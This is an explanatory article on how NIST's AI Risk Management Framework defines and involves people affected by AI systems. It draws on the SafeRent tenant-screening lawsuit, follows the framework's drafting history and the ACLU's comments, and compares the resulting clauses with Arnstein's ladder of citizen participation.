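# "Affected individuals and communities" in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

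## Who counts as an affected individual or community?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build, buy or use AI. NIST calls anyone with a role in an AI system's lifecycle an "AI actor". Most AI actors are people such as developers, testers and managers, but NIST also includes "affected individuals/communities", meaning people and groups that a system affects even if they never use it.

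Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, is an affected individual. In May 2021 a management company turned down her application for a flat because of a score from SafeRent, a product that landlords buy to screen tenants. Louis scored 324 and needed 443, according to The Guardian's *She didn't get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024). SafeRent's 11-page report on her included the score and a recommendation to decline, but no explanation of how the software had weighed the information about her. Louis had a low credit score, but she also had a housing voucher, which guaranteed the landlord part of the rent from public funds, and a reference from her landlord of 17 years. When she tried to appeal, the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches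 final settlement*.

The landlord may have known little more than Louis did. Louis and other plaintiffs later brought a class action, and their *Amended Complaint* (2022) alleges that SafeRent gives landlords only a final score and an "approve" or "deny", and hides how its algorithm works from landlords, applicants and the public. SafeRent maintained that landlords make the decision, and its report on Louis did indicate that the management company had set the passing score. SafeRent settled in November 2024 for more than $2.2 million and admitted no fault.

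The case gives named examples of NIST's categories, but it doesn't test the framework, which NIST published some 20 months after Louis was rejected. SafeRent's product also fits NIST's definition of an AI system, although the company describes its model as "rules-based", because NIST includes any machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions".

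### The framework in outline

NIST wrote the framework under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to help organisations manage the risks of AI and promote its trustworthy use. The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The guidance is voluntary and covers all sectors and uses, and organisations may adopt the parts that suit their resources. According to a notice above the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), version 1.0 is being revised, but the text below the notice is still the 2023 version.

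The working part of the document, which NIST calls the Core, has four functions:

- Govern: the organisation sets up policies, responsibilities and a culture of risk management.
- Map: it establishes a system's context and likely impacts, so that it can make a first decision on whether to go ahead. This is the function with the most bearing on affected people.
- Measure: it tests the system and tracks its risks.
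- Manage: it puts resources into treating those risks and responds when something goes wrong.

The functions are divided into 19 categories, and the categories into 72 numbered subcategories. Map 5.2, for example, is the second subcategory in the fifth category of the Map function. Each subcategory describes an outcome that an organisation would be able to show, though NIST cautions that the full set is not a checklist. The Playbook, an online companion, has optional suggestions for achieving each outcome.

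### The definition and its edges

NIST defines affected individuals and communities in *Appendix A* of the framework. The category covers "all individuals, groups, communities, or organizations" affected "directly or indirectly" by AI systems or by decisions that rely on what those systems produce. People in this category may never use the system or have any contact with it.

NIST's category covers people affected by an AI system or by decisions based on its output, so Louis belongs in it whether the software rejected her or the landlord did so because of her score. SafeRent's lawyers argued in court that the company should not be liable for discrimination, because it only scored applicants and left the choice to landlords. Whatever its merits as a legal defence, that argument does not change whether Louis counts as affected under NIST's definition.

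The word "indirectly" widens the group much further. Louis was looking after a granddaughter, who presumably had a stake in where the two of them would live. Whoever got the flat instead was also affected, since NIST treats impacts as positive, negative or both. There is no minimum size of effect. A person can also be affected without knowing that a system exists, which matters because people often aren't told that an algorithm contributed to a decision about them.

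Organisations can also be affected. The third plaintiff in the SafeRent case was the Community Action Agency of Somerville, a non-profit that helps voucher holders find homes and that sued on its own behalf. The screening software did not score the agency itself, but its director, David Gibbs, said in a National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2022) press release that the software made it "almost impossible" to place families in many developments.

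A category this wide is hard to act on. For example, a firm that sells tenant scores nationwide affects every applicant it scores, their households, the people who compete with them for flats and the charities that help them. The firm could not talk to all of them, and Appendix A has no rule for choosing among them, so each organisation has to decide for itself whom to consult.

NIST distinguishes affected people from some related groups, including end users, who "use the system for specific purposes" and range from AI experts to first-time users. In the SafeRent case, the end user was the management company, whose staff ordered the report and acted on it. Louis supplied information and received a result, but she did not use the product for any purpose of her own. The distinction also matters in the framework's discussion of residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has done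 what it intends to do. NIST writes that this risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". It then explains that documenting the risk will inform end users, but does not mention informing anyone else.

The general public is a vaguer group. NIST expects it to experience the good and bad impacts of AI directly, and to include individuals, communities and consumers "associated with the context" in which an organisation develops or deploys a system. This description is hard to distinguish from that of affected individuals and communities. The difference seems to be distance from a particular system. For example, SafeRent affected Louis, while the general public lives in a country where landlords use such products. The respondents to a 2024 Consumer Reports survey would count as general public. Most of them were uncomfortable with algorithms making decisions about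 housing, jobs and healthcare, whether or not an algorithm had ever scored them. NIST gives the public a correspondingly limited role, which is to provide "the motivation for actions taken by the AI actors". That wording seems to exclude the public from the AI actors, although it appears under the heading "Additional AI actors".

The framework places advocacy groups and civil society organisations under "other AI actors", along with trade associations, standards bodies, researchers and environmental groups. All of them may provide norms or guidance for managing AI risks. TechTonic Justice fits this description. Its founder, the lawyer Kevin De Liban, published a report in 2024 on how AI decisions affect nearly all of the 92 million Americans on low incomes. Such a group may speak for affected people without being affected itself.

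One party can hold several of these roles. The Somerville agency is an affected organisation when the scores hinder its work, and a civil society organisation when it campaigns about them. A landlord who loses a reliable tenant because of a misleading score is both an end user and an affected individual. The only test for being affected is whether the system, or a decision based on it, makes some difference to you.

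### Two audiences

NIST wrote the framework for two sets of readers, and affected people belong to the second. The split follows a scheme from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) groups the features of an AI system into five "dimensions": People & Planet, Economic Context, Data & Input, AI Model, and Task & Output. NIST broadened the economic context to "application context" and gave testing more prominence.

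According to NIST's *Audience* (2023), the primary audience works in the four dimensions other than People & Planet. These are the people who design, build, deploy, evaluate or use AI systems, or manage that work, and they drive the effort to control the risks. SafeRent and the management company would belong to this audience.

People & Planet sits at the centre of NIST's diagram and represents human rights and the well-being of society and the planet. In a conference session that the OECD wrote up, Marko Grobelnik, one of the experts behind the OECD's own scheme, explained that the OECD had put People & Planet at the centre because most contributors to a public consultation in June 2021 asked for a more explicit focus on it. In NIST's version, the actors in this dimension are a "separate AI RMF audience who informs the primary audience". They include "potentially impacted individuals and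 communities", the advocacy and standards groups already described, and end users, but the list omits the general public. End users belong to both audiences, since using AI is also one of the activities that define the primary audience.

NIST names four things that this second audience can do:

- help others to grasp the context of a system and its impacts, both potential and actual;
- be a source of "formal or quasi-formal norms and guidance" for managing risk;
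- "designate boundaries for AI operation", whether technical, societal, legal or ethical;
- promote discussion of the tradeoffs among civil liberties, equity, the environment and the economy.

The third item, designating boundaries, is by far the strongest, because it means deciding what a system may not do. The other three are ways of contributing to somebody else's thinking. A tenants' group might designate a boundary by declaring that no landlord should score an applicant whose rent the government largely pays. Louis and her fellow plaintiffs got roughly this boundary, but through a lawsuit and a settlement, under which SafeRent may not, for five years, score voucher holders or recommend whether to accept them. NIST uses the word "can" and doesn't say in this passage what the primary audience should do once someone has designated a boundary.

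### Actors without an active role

It is hard to call Louis an AI actor. NIST's executive summary uses the OECD's definition, which limits the term to those who "play an active role" in an AI system's lifecycle, such as the people and organisations that deploy or operate AI. The lifecycle runs from planning and design through to operation and monitoring, and Louis, who applied for a flat, had no active role in any of it.

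The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a non-binding statement of principles last revised in 2024, defines stakeholders as "all organisations and individuals involved in, or affected by, AI systems, directly or indirectly", and describes AI actors as "a subset of stakeholders". Both definitions date from the 2019 text, before NIST wrote its framework. Under them, SafeRent and the management company are both AI actors and stakeholders, while Louis is only a stakeholder.

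The OECD uses the distinction to set out who has duties and to whom. All stakeholders should engage in responsible stewardship of AI, but the more specific duties apply to AI actors, who should respect human rights, disclose information about their systems and be accountable for how those systems work. One of these duties is to provide information that lets people "adversely affected by an AI system" challenge its output.

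NIST's definition of affected people is close to the second half of the OECD's definition of stakeholders, including the phrase "directly or indirectly". NIST has in effect moved that half under the heading of AI actors, while still quoting the narrower definition of AI actors, and does not explain why. It may have followed the OECD's own looser usage. A slide presentation of the classification scheme by the OECD (2022) has the line "Actors include end-users & stakeholders" under People & Planet, although an OECD article announcing the same scheme distinguishes actors from stakeholders.

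NIST's wider use of "AI actors" changes how one reads the rest of the framework, because many subcategories call for feedback from, or engagement with, "relevant AI actors". Under the OECD's definition, an organisation could meet these requirements by talking to its developers, vendors and customers. Under NIST's, affected people may count too. Measure 4.3, on consultation, and Manage 4.3, on reporting incidents, explicitly include them with the phrase "relevant AI actors, including affected communities". But NIST is inconsistent, because Measure 1.3 lists "affected communities" separately after AI actors from outside the team, as if they were not AI actors. Where a subcategory says only "relevant AI actors", a reader who follows the executive summary will leave affected people out, while one who follows Appendix A will have to judge whether they are "relevant".

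The wider use of the term also appears to give affected people responsibilities they can't carry out. NIST writes that it is "the joint responsibility of all AI actors" to determine whether AI is an appropriate tool for a given purpose. Taken literally, that statement makes Louis partly responsible for deciding whether her prospective landlord should score its applicants. NIST can hardly have meant that, and it notes elsewhere that actors' responsibilities differ with their roles. But the OECD's narrower term avoids the problem because it covers only people who can carry out the duties attached to it.

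NIST gives affected people an active role in one place. Appendix A lists "members of impacted communities" among the actors who carry out AI design, next to data scientists, product managers and lawyers. Design actors "create the concept and objectives of AI systems" and are responsible for planning and for collecting data. A voucher holder who helped SafeRent decide what its score should measure, and whether to count the voucher, would be an AI actor under both the OECD's and NIST's definitions, and so would belong to the primary audience. Louis is not in this position, and only a handful of people could be for any one system. NIST does not specify how an organisation should choose them. It also lists them only under design. The actors it names for impact assessment, the task of working out what a system does to people, are assessors and evaluators with technical, human factors, socio-cultural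 and legal expertise.

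## How does the framework ask organisations to involve affected people?

NIST covers the involvement of affected people mainly in Map, the function an organisation works through before first deciding whether to go ahead with a system. In its introduction to Map, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends engaging with people outside the team that built the system, including "potentially impacted communities". However, none of Map's 18 subcategories names these communities as people to talk to. The subcategories that mention outsiders refer to "relevant AI actors" or "those external to the team", and an organisation could take either phrase to mean its customers. NIST explicitly names affected people only in a few subcategories of Measure and Manage, which mostly apply after that first decision.

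NIST gives practical reasons for consulting outsiders, such as checking an organisation's assumptions about where and how people will use a system and foreseeing unintended uses. But the amount of engagement "may vary" with the system's risk level, the makeup of the internal team and the organisation's policies. Varying it by risk makes sense, since software that sorts holiday photos needs less consultation than software that helps decide who gets a flat. The organisation controls the other two factors, though, and could decide that its staff are already diverse enough or adopt a policy of not consulting anyone.

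To see how much room this leaves, suppose a vendor is planning a tool that will score 50,000 rental applicants a year for landlords and wrongly flag 2 per cent of them, or 1,000 people, as likely bad tenants.

### Map, step by step

Most of the detail on how to involve people is in the Playbook. NIST's *Map*, the Playbook page for this function, lists suggested actions for every subcategory, and a thorough vendor would read it alongside the framework.

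The vendor would start with Map 1.1, under which an organisation documents a system's purpose, setting and users, and its possible good and bad impacts on individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet. Here the users are landlords, and the individuals include applicants. In the Playbook, NIST suggests considering alternatives that don't involve AI, and notes that community groups can help to "delineate the bounds of acceptable deployment". The vendor might ask a tenants' group whether the tool should score people with housing vouchers at all, and compare the tool with phoning an applicant's previous landlords.

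In Map 1.2, NIST wants the people who establish the context to reflect "demographic diversity and broad domain and user experience expertise", and wants the organisation to document their participation. The Playbook adds "lived experiences". The vendor could put a housing lawyer on the team, and someone who has rented with a voucher. That person would not be a spokesperson for voucher holders, though. NIST cautions that the benefit of a diverse staff comes from how the group behaves, not from the "presumed beliefs of individual workers". One of the Playbook's documentation questions for this subcategory covers which perspectives stakeholders shared and how the organisation integrated them, which goes beyond the subcategory itself.

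The vendor also has to set its risk tolerance under Map 1.5. NIST suggests identifying a level of risk above which the organisation will not deploy the system. The same tool, used on the same applicants, would pass comfortably if the vendor accepted wrong flags for 3 per cent of applicants but fail if the limit were 1 per cent. NIST ties other steps to this limit, including one on consulting affected communities.

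Under Map 1.6, the organisation sets requirements for the system, which should be "elicited from and understood by relevant AI actors". NIST's example of a requirement is that the system "shall respect the privacy of its users". In tenant screening, that would protect the landlords who use the tool, while the sensitive records belong to the applicants. The Playbook is much more specific about affected people. NIST suggests:

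- assessing potential impacts at all stages of the system's life, in collaboration with potentially impacted communities, among others;
- including those communities in the "formulation of priorities, definitions and outcomes" during impact assessments;
- researching the values and circumstances of the people whom the system will affect, and using the findings to decide which data to select.

The word "definitions" in that list is important because the vendor has to define a bad tenant before it can predict one. Applicants may well object to a definition that counts every eviction case a landlord has filed, including those the landlord lost. They might also ask for a requirement that no engineer had thought of, such as letting applicants see and correct the records behind a flag before the landlord receives the score.

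In Map 3.1, NIST asks organisations only to examine and document a system's benefits, but in the Playbook it encourages "regular and meaningful communication with potentially affected groups and communities" and suggests using their feedback on what they see as the benefits. It also suggests checking that the organisation has staff who can gather this feedback and turn it into design changes. This is sensible because a data science team may never have run a focus group. Some applicants might want the tool. For example, a person with a poor credit score who has never missed a rent payment could gain from software that gives weight to rent payments.

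The matching subcategory, Map 3.2, covers the monetary and non-monetary costs of a system's errors. The vendor would record the application fees that wrongly flagged people lose, the extra weeks they spend in temporary housing and the children who have to change schools. NIST suggests that organisations work with potentially impacted communities to identify who or what could be harmed, and when and how. It limits this suggestion to cases where the negative impacts "are not direct or obvious", but an organisation may not know which impacts it has missed until it asks those communities.

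Error rates can vary greatly depending on who is applying. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 applicants hold vouchers, and 600 of the 1,000 wrong flags fall on them. The error rate is then 6 per cent for voucher holders and 1 per cent for everybody else, a difference that the overall figure of 2 per cent doesn't show. A tenants' group would probably tell the vendor to check voucher holders separately, which the vendor might not think to do.

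In Map 5.1, the organisation estimates how likely each impact is and how large it would be. NIST lists the evidence it can use: expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports, feedback from people outside the team, "or other data". Outside feedback is especially valuable in tenant screening because a landlord who turns down a wrongly flagged applicant never finds out that she would have paid the rent, so the vendor's records don't show the mistake. Complaints are a poor substitute for this missing data. If only 50 of the 1,000 wrongly flagged people complain, the error rate calculated from complaints will be 0.1 per cent, one-twentieth of the true rate. A thorough vendor would survey a sample of rejected applicants, check some of the flags by hand, and read about earlier cases such as SafeRent's.

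Map 5.2 comes closest to a standing duty to consult. Organisations should have and document "practices and personnel for supporting regular engagement with relevant AI actors" and for integrating their feedback about impacts, including unanticipated ones. The Playbook suggests setting up the process "at the earliest stages of system formulation" and having a team independent of design and development assess impacts. NIST points out that once a system is in use, stakeholders may know of harms or benefits that its makers do not. For the vendor, this might mean a named employee with a budget who meets applicants and tenants' groups every quarter and records what the company changed as a result.

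In Map 5.2, "relevant AI actors" more clearly includes affected people than it does elsewhere. NIST added searchable tags for AI actors to the Playbook in August 2023, according to its *Playbook Audit Log*. A copy of the Map 5.2 entry on a third-party site, myctrl.tools' *MAP-5.2*, has eight such tags, including "Affected Individuals and Communities". However, the tag does not appear in the framework itself, and the Playbook's suggested actions for Map 5.2 refer to "system end users and other key stakeholders".

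By this point, the organisation should know enough to make an "initial go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. In the Playbook's discussion of risk tolerance, NIST writes that such decisions "can take stakeholder feedback into account" but should remain independent of stakeholders' vested financial or reputational interests. It adds that an organisation may consider a "no-go" if mapping the risks proves too difficult. The vendor in the example now knows that its tool wrongly flags 6 per cent of voucher holders. It could abandon the tool, fix it, leave voucher holders out of it or launch it as it is. NIST doesn't prescribe any of these options, but it expects the organisation to keep applying Map as circumstances change. In Manage 1.1, the organisation determines again whether to proceed.

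### How little a thin reading requires

The same vendor could complete Map without speaking to a single applicant. It would list "applicants" as an affected group (1.1) and assemble a varied team from its own staff (1.2). It would collect requirements from landlords and engineers, who are AI actors under any definition (1.6). It would record under costs that the tool wrongly flags 2 per cent of applicants and that this is within the company's risk tolerance (3.2). It would estimate the likelihood and magnitude of impacts from its own test results, since NIST's list of evidence ends with "or other data" (5.1). An account manager would call the largest landlords every quarter and pass on their comments (5.2), and the vendor would then decide to go ahead.

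This reading is weakest at Map 5.2, where the tag counts against it, and it ignores the advice in Map's introduction. Otherwise, the vendor hasn't clearly gone against any sentence in the subcategories. It has documented everything but still doesn't know about the voucher holders, and may not learn about them until a lawyer contacts it.

All the suggestions in NIST's Playbook are optional, including those on involving affected people. On the Playbook's front page, NIST tells organisations that they may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to their use case or interests. In its FAQs, NIST adds that it doesn't expect users to review all the suggestions, let alone implement them. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, calls the suggestions for Map "actionable instructions", which is stronger than NIST's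 own description. The framework gives organisations similar freedom over its subcategories, so a vendor can leave out Map 5.2. NIST plans to update the Playbook after revising the framework, so the wording of the suggestions may change.

### Where NIST names affected people

Five of the framework's 72 subcategories refer to "affected communities" or "impacted communities". One of them, Measure 1.2, gives them no part to play. It is about keeping metrics and controls up to date, and mentions affected communities only because the organisation should include reports of errors and of potential impacts on them. In the other four, NIST has the organisation do something with or for affected people:

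- Measure 1.3: consult them, along with domain experts, users and outside AI actors, in support of regular assessments of the system, "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance".
- Measure 3.3: set up ways for them and for end users "to report problems and appeal system outcomes", and build the results into how it evaluates the system.
- Measure 4.3: identify and document whether performance has got better or worse, based on consultations with "relevant AI actors, including affected communities" and on data from the field.
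- Manage 4.3: tell them about incidents and errors.

Measure 3.3 is the most useful of these to an individual. A vendor that followed it would give a rejected applicant such as Mary Louis a way to appeal, and would also learn from the appeals. If 200 of the 1,000 wrongly flagged applicants appealed and won, the vendor would know that its tool wrongly flags at least 0.4 per cent of applicants, whatever its own tests had shown. Manage 4.1 supports this by including "appeal and override" in the plans for monitoring a system after its release. NIST doesn't specify who should hear an appeal, how quickly, or whether a person who wins should get anything, so a vendor might satisfy Measure 3.3 with an email inbox that it checks once a month.

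An organisation can avoid consultation under Measure 1.3 much more easily, because it sets its own risk tolerance and then uses it to decide whether consultation is necessary. The vendor that chose a limit of 3 per cent could conclude that a tool with an error rate of 2 per cent needs no input from applicants. If it had chosen 1 per cent, that conclusion would be harder to justify.

Manage 4.3 has no such condition, but it leaves the vendor some choice in how to inform people. If the vendor discovers the 600 wrong flags among voucher holders, it could write to each person, or it could put a notice on its website and count that as informing the "community". Only the letter would be of much use to someone still looking for a flat. The vendor can't send letters unless it has kept people's contact details, which it would need to have planned for during Map.

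NIST allows organisations to perform the functions in any order, but expects most to start with Map once their governance is in place, and to turn to Measure and Manage if they decide to proceed. An organisation that follows this order will reach its first explicit instruction to consult affected communities only after it has decided to proceed. Until then, it has only the general advice in Map's introduction and whatever it chooses to take from the Playbook.

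Govern, which applies throughout, fills part of the gap. Govern 5 covers "robust engagement with relevant AI actors". Under Govern 5.1, the organisation has policies to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate" feedback from people outside the team about impacts on individuals and society. Under Govern 5.2, the team regularly incorporates "adjudicated feedback" from relevant AI actors into the system's design. "Adjudicated" presumably means that someone, likely from within the organisation, has first judged which feedback deserves action. Neither subcategory names affected people, although it would be odd to gather feedback about impacts on individuals without asking any of them.

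### Generative AI

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) adapts this guidance to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It includes suggested actions for 49 of the 72 subcategories. The profile would apply to the tenant-screening vendor if, for example, the company added a language model to summarise each applicant's rental history.

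Under each subcategory, the Profile lists the types of AI actor concerned. "Affected Individuals and Communities" appears in 10 of the 49 lists: Govern 4.3 and 5.1; Map 5.1 and 5.2; Measure 1.3, 2.11 and 3.3; and Manage 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3. So NIST considers affected people relevant to both subcategories of Map 5, which supports the more generous reading of "relevant AI actors" there.

The suggested actions don't always match the label. Map 5.2 has the label, and its two actions are regular engagement with "downstream AI Actors" to find unanticipated impacts, and with those responsible for a system's inputs, such as suppliers of data and algorithms. "Downstream" could include affected people, since NIST counts "those potentially impacted" among downstream stakeholders elsewhere in the Profile, but a vendor could also take it to mean the businesses that buy its product. One of the clearest suggestions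 comes under Measure 1.1, which doesn't have the label. It is that organisations seek "active and direct feedback from affected communities" to monitor and improve a system's outputs.

Some of the other actions are more concrete than anything in the framework itself. Under Measure 2.11, on fairness, NIST suggests developing custom metrics with affected communities, and engaging directly with potentially impacted communities to identify which groups a system might affect. An organisation can't consult people it doesn't know it affects, and the second suggestion addresses that problem. Under Measure 3.3, NIST suggests using focus groups and community forums to gather feedback about the origin and quality of generated content, and checking whether impacted communities know about these channels. Under Govern 5.1, it suggests setting aside time and resources for outreach.

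The Profile has no entries for Map 1.6, 3.1 or 3.2, which have some of the Playbook's best suggestions on affected people. NIST explains that it concentrated on the four topics its working group had considered: governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. It encourages organisations to use the Playbook for generative AI as well, so the suggestions for those three subcategories still apply, but readers have to look them up in the Playbook.

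An appendix to the Profile describes how to gather what NIST calls "structured public feedback". It covers field tests, in which people try a system under realistic conditions, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce harmful or inaccurate output. It also covers "participatory engagement methods", the only one of the three that NIST defines partly by the involvement of affected communities. The methods are fairly modest:

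- focus groups, which NIST describes as being "with select experts";
- small user studies, with people who represent a group or population;
- anonymous surveys, to gauge reactions to specific features.

Organisations can use these methods ad hoc or in a more structured way, and more commonly do so early in development. The results can inform decisions about designing a system, approving it for deployment or withdrawing it. Under Measure 4.2, NIST suggests that organisations verify and document that they have incorporated the results into their go/no-go decisions. An outsider with access to the documents could then check whether the exercise had any effect.

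NIST uses firmer language about how to treat participants than about whether to consult them. It says organisations should meet human-subject research requirements and follow good practice, which includes getting participants' informed consent and paying them. Under Measure 2.2, it also suggests letting human subjects withdraw, or revoke consent for the present or future use of their data. It doesn't suggest a rate of pay. If the vendor ran five focus groups of eight rejected applicants and paid each person $75, the fees would come to $3,000, though finding the applicants and acting on what they said would cost much more.

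## How much influence does the framework give them?

Under version 1.0, affected people can advise an organisation and may be able to appeal a decision about themselves, but NIST gives them no say over whether the organisation uses a system. While the framework was a draft, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had asked for them to have much more influence.

### What the ACLU wanted

The second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), which came out in August, gave affected people an "important consultative role" towards those who build and run AI systems. In its comment of 29 September, the ACLU (2022) objected to the word "consultative". It wanted NIST to treat impacted communities as "key decision-makers", and to advise organisations to let people:

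- opt out of data collection or algorithmic evaluation "without penalty or punishment";
- correct inaccurate information;
- contest a particular decision, or the use of a system altogether;
- obtain recourse, especially if a system has harmed them.

For someone like Mary Louis, opting out might mean that the landlord phones her previous landlord instead of buying a score, and that she keeps her place in the queue in the meantime. The ACLU didn't think explanations were enough on their own, because the organisation that makes a decision often writes the explanation too, and can slant it. It also warned about tools that spread through a whole market. If every landlord relies on a bad score, a tenant can't avoid it by looking elsewhere.

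The ACLU also wanted more guidance on whether to build a system at all. For example, software to detect fraudulent benefit claims might cost millions to build, millions more to audit, and still more to compensate people who wrongly lost their benefits. Not using it could be cheaper, even if an agency paid out more in benefits. The ACLU wanted organisations to compare AI with simpler methods throughout a system's life, and to announce in advance what would make them withdraw it.

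The ACLU argues, in part, that affected people know things that developers don't. It describes an algorithm that predicted how much patients would spend on health care. Hospitals used the predictions to judge who needed extra care. Black patients had less money and less access to care, so the software made them look healthier than white patients with the same needs. The ACLU argues that users and affected communities could have foreseen this misuse if they had helped design the tool. That is plausible for hospital staff, but less so for patients, who would have had to know what the algorithm was predicting. The argument also supports asking people early, which an organisation can do without letting them decide anything.

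The ACLU's argument about incentives is a better reason to share the decision. The ACLU thinks it is unrealistic to expect a company to follow voluntary guidance and give up a tool it has already invested in. A tenants' group has no such investment to protect. However, the ACLU also expects companies to keep putting profit first unless a regulator or a binding agreement enforces the framework, so by its own reasoning, better wording from NIST would not have been enough.

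### How the clauses changed

The first draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), from March, had no separate category for affected people and put individuals and communities under the general public. NIST added the category in August. The clauses with the most bearing on their influence changed as follows:

| Subject | March 2022 draft | August 2022 draft | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
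|---|---|---|---|
| Role of affected people | Ideally "involved or represented" in managing risk | "Important consultative role" | An audience that "informs" the primary one |
| Outside engagement in Map | A plan for continuous engagement, plus outreach | Map "necessitates" it | Map is "enhanced" by it, and it "may vary" |
| Consulting affected communities | Map 4: "ideally", when weighing benefits against risks | Measure 1.3: no condition | Measure 1.3: "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" |
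| Appeals | Manage 3: part of monitoring plans | Manage 4.1: part of monitoring plans | Manage 4.1, plus Measure 3.3 for end users and impacted communities |
| Team that informs decisions | Internal and external personnel | Internal and external personnel | A diverse team, with no mention of external personnel |
| Alternatives to the system | "Viable alternative systems" | "Viable alternative systems" | "Viable non-AI alternative systems" |

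The clause on consulting communities became firmer and then weaker. In March, it was part of a Map 4 subcategory under which a system's benefits should outweigh its risks. Ideally, an independent third party, or experts who hadn't built the system, would make that judgement and consult impacted communities. In August, NIST moved the independent experts and the consultation to Measure 1.3, keeping similar wording but dropping "ideally". Version 1.0 then added the condition about risk tolerance.

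The August wording was therefore the strongest of the three, but the move to Measure removed the say that the March wording would have given communities in judging whether the system was worth having. From August, organisations were instead to consult them on regular assessments, which most would reach after deciding to proceed.

NIST also cut the word "community" from Map 5.2, which covers regular engagement. The August version was about design and referred to "actionable user and community feedback". NIST dropped the design context too, but added that organisations should document their practices.

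NIST softened the surrounding text as well. In March, NIST wrote that input from a broad and diverse set of stakeholders "is required throughout the AI lifecycle". In August, it wrote that more diverse input "can enhance" the chances of identifying benefits, and in version 1.0 it added the condition "when properly resourced". The March draft also included communities among those whose policies and norms should set the limits of acceptable risk. In the later versions, such norms can only influence an organisation's risk tolerance.

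Other changes favoured affected people. Both drafts mentioned "appeal and override", but neither specified who could appeal. Measure 3.3, which specifies who can, was not in the August draft. NIST also added Manage 4.3, on telling affected communities about incidents, and named those communities in Measure 4.3.

### Which requests NIST met

The ACLU had the most success on the question of whether to use AI. NIST added "non-AI" to Manage 2.1 and wrote a new subcategory, Govern 1.7, on phasing out systems safely. However, none of the 72 subcategories includes publishing the conditions under which an organisation would withdraw a system. Many others commented on the drafts, so the ACLU may not have prompted every change.

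NIST partly met the request for ways to contest decisions and obtain recourse. Under Measure 3.3, a rejected rental applicant can appeal her own result, but the subcategory doesn't cover challenges to the landlord's general use of scores or any remedy if she wins her appeal.

No subcategory covers opting out or correcting data. An organisation could offer either as part of its work on privacy or appeals, but the framework doesn't suggest doing so. The Generative AI Profile suggests letting people withdraw from tests, but that doesn't help people affected by the finished product, such as a tenant whose landlord uses it.

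NIST did not make affected communities decision-makers. It replaced "consultative role" with the statement that they inform the primary audience, which means much the same thing. It did add them to the people who may "designate boundaries" and to the design actors in Appendix A. But the ACLU had asked for them to have a place in the decision-making under Govern 3.1, and NIST instead deleted the reference there to external personnel. The ACLU also wanted communities to help choose which risks an organisation measures, but under Measure 1.1 the organisation chooses and documents what it leaves out.

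Under Manage 1.4, a clause NIST wrote for version 1.0, an organisation documents the remaining risks to those who acquire the system and to end users. The clause does not mention affected people.

### Where the clauses stand on Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US housing department, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in 1969. She wanted to distinguish participation that gives people power from participation that only looks as if it does. Her ladder has eight rungs in three groups:

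- Non-participation: manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to win people over or "cure" them.
- Tokenism: informing, consultation and placation, in which people receive information, give opinions or get a few seats, while officials keep the decision.
- Citizen power: partnership, delegated power and citizen control, in which people share the decision, hold most of the authority over it, or run the programme themselves.

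Suppose a tenants' group wants the vendor from the earlier example to stop scoring voucher holders. If the vendor sends the group its error rates, that is informing, and if it holds a meeting and takes notes, that is consultation. Arnstein would call it placation if the vendor gave the group one of nine seats on a review board, where the other members could outvote it. Under a partnership, the vendor and the group would have to agree before the launch. With delegated power, the group could veto the scoring of voucher holders.

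Most of NIST's clauses belong in the middle group. Manage 4.3 is informing, because the organisation tells the community about an incident. Measure 1.3, Measure 4.3 and Govern 5.1 are consultation, as is Map 5.2 if "relevant AI actors" includes affected people. Under these clauses, organisations collect views but may disregard them. Govern 5.2 calls for "adjudicated feedback", which is closer to placation, Arnstein's term for arrangements in which people may advise at length but those in power judge the merit of their advice.

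The design role in Appendix A could be placation, if the community member can be outvoted, or partnership, if not. Designating boundaries amounts to consultation for now, because organisations do not have to respect them. It would count as delegated power only if they did.

Measure 3.3 doesn't fit well on the ladder, because the ladder is about collective power over a programme. An applicant who wins an appeal may get a flat, which could matter more to her than a seat on a board, but the tool may keep scoring everyone else as before.

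The framework does not get beyond tokenism, because none of its 72 subcategories gives affected people a veto, a guaranteed seat where the organisation makes decisions, or a budget to hire experts, such as a statistician to check the vendor's figures. Organisations also have no duty to answer or publish feedback. Under Map 5.2 they document how they integrate it, but the people who gave it may never see the document.

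Arnstein admitted that her ladder was a simplification. A higher rung also isn't always better, since few people would want to co-manage a low-risk product.

### Should NIST have gone further?

NIST could have included opt-outs in the framework, even though a voluntary framework can't confer rights. It could have written that "processes for people to opt out are established", as it did for appeals. Nobody could have enforced that subcategory, because NIST described the August draft as "law- and regulation-agnostic" and not a compliance mechanism, and only a law or a contract could force a landlord to accept an opt-out. An organisation could ignore it like any other subcategory, but a buyer could ask a vendor whether it had followed it.

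Industry comments put more weight on keeping consultation proportionate. BSA, a trade association for software companies, compared the March draft with its own framework, under which companies consult outside stakeholders "as necessary" where their internal team lacks diversity. BSA also wanted companies to document the benefits and harms for each group of stakeholders. NIST's version 1.0 similarly lets engagement vary with the makeup of the team. BSA's position is reasonable for low-risk products, but a company can't always tell how risky its product is before it has spoken to the people affected, and a diverse team of software engineers may not include anyone who has rented with a housing voucher.

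A fixed rule for when to consult affected people would keep engagement proportionate without leaving the choice to the company. The ACLU regards systems that directly affect people's livelihood, liberty or family as inherently high-risk. NIST writes that a system may deserve higher priority if its outputs affect humans directly or indirectly. NIST could have made consultation the norm for systems used in areas such as housing, jobs and health care, and left other systems to each organisation's judgement.

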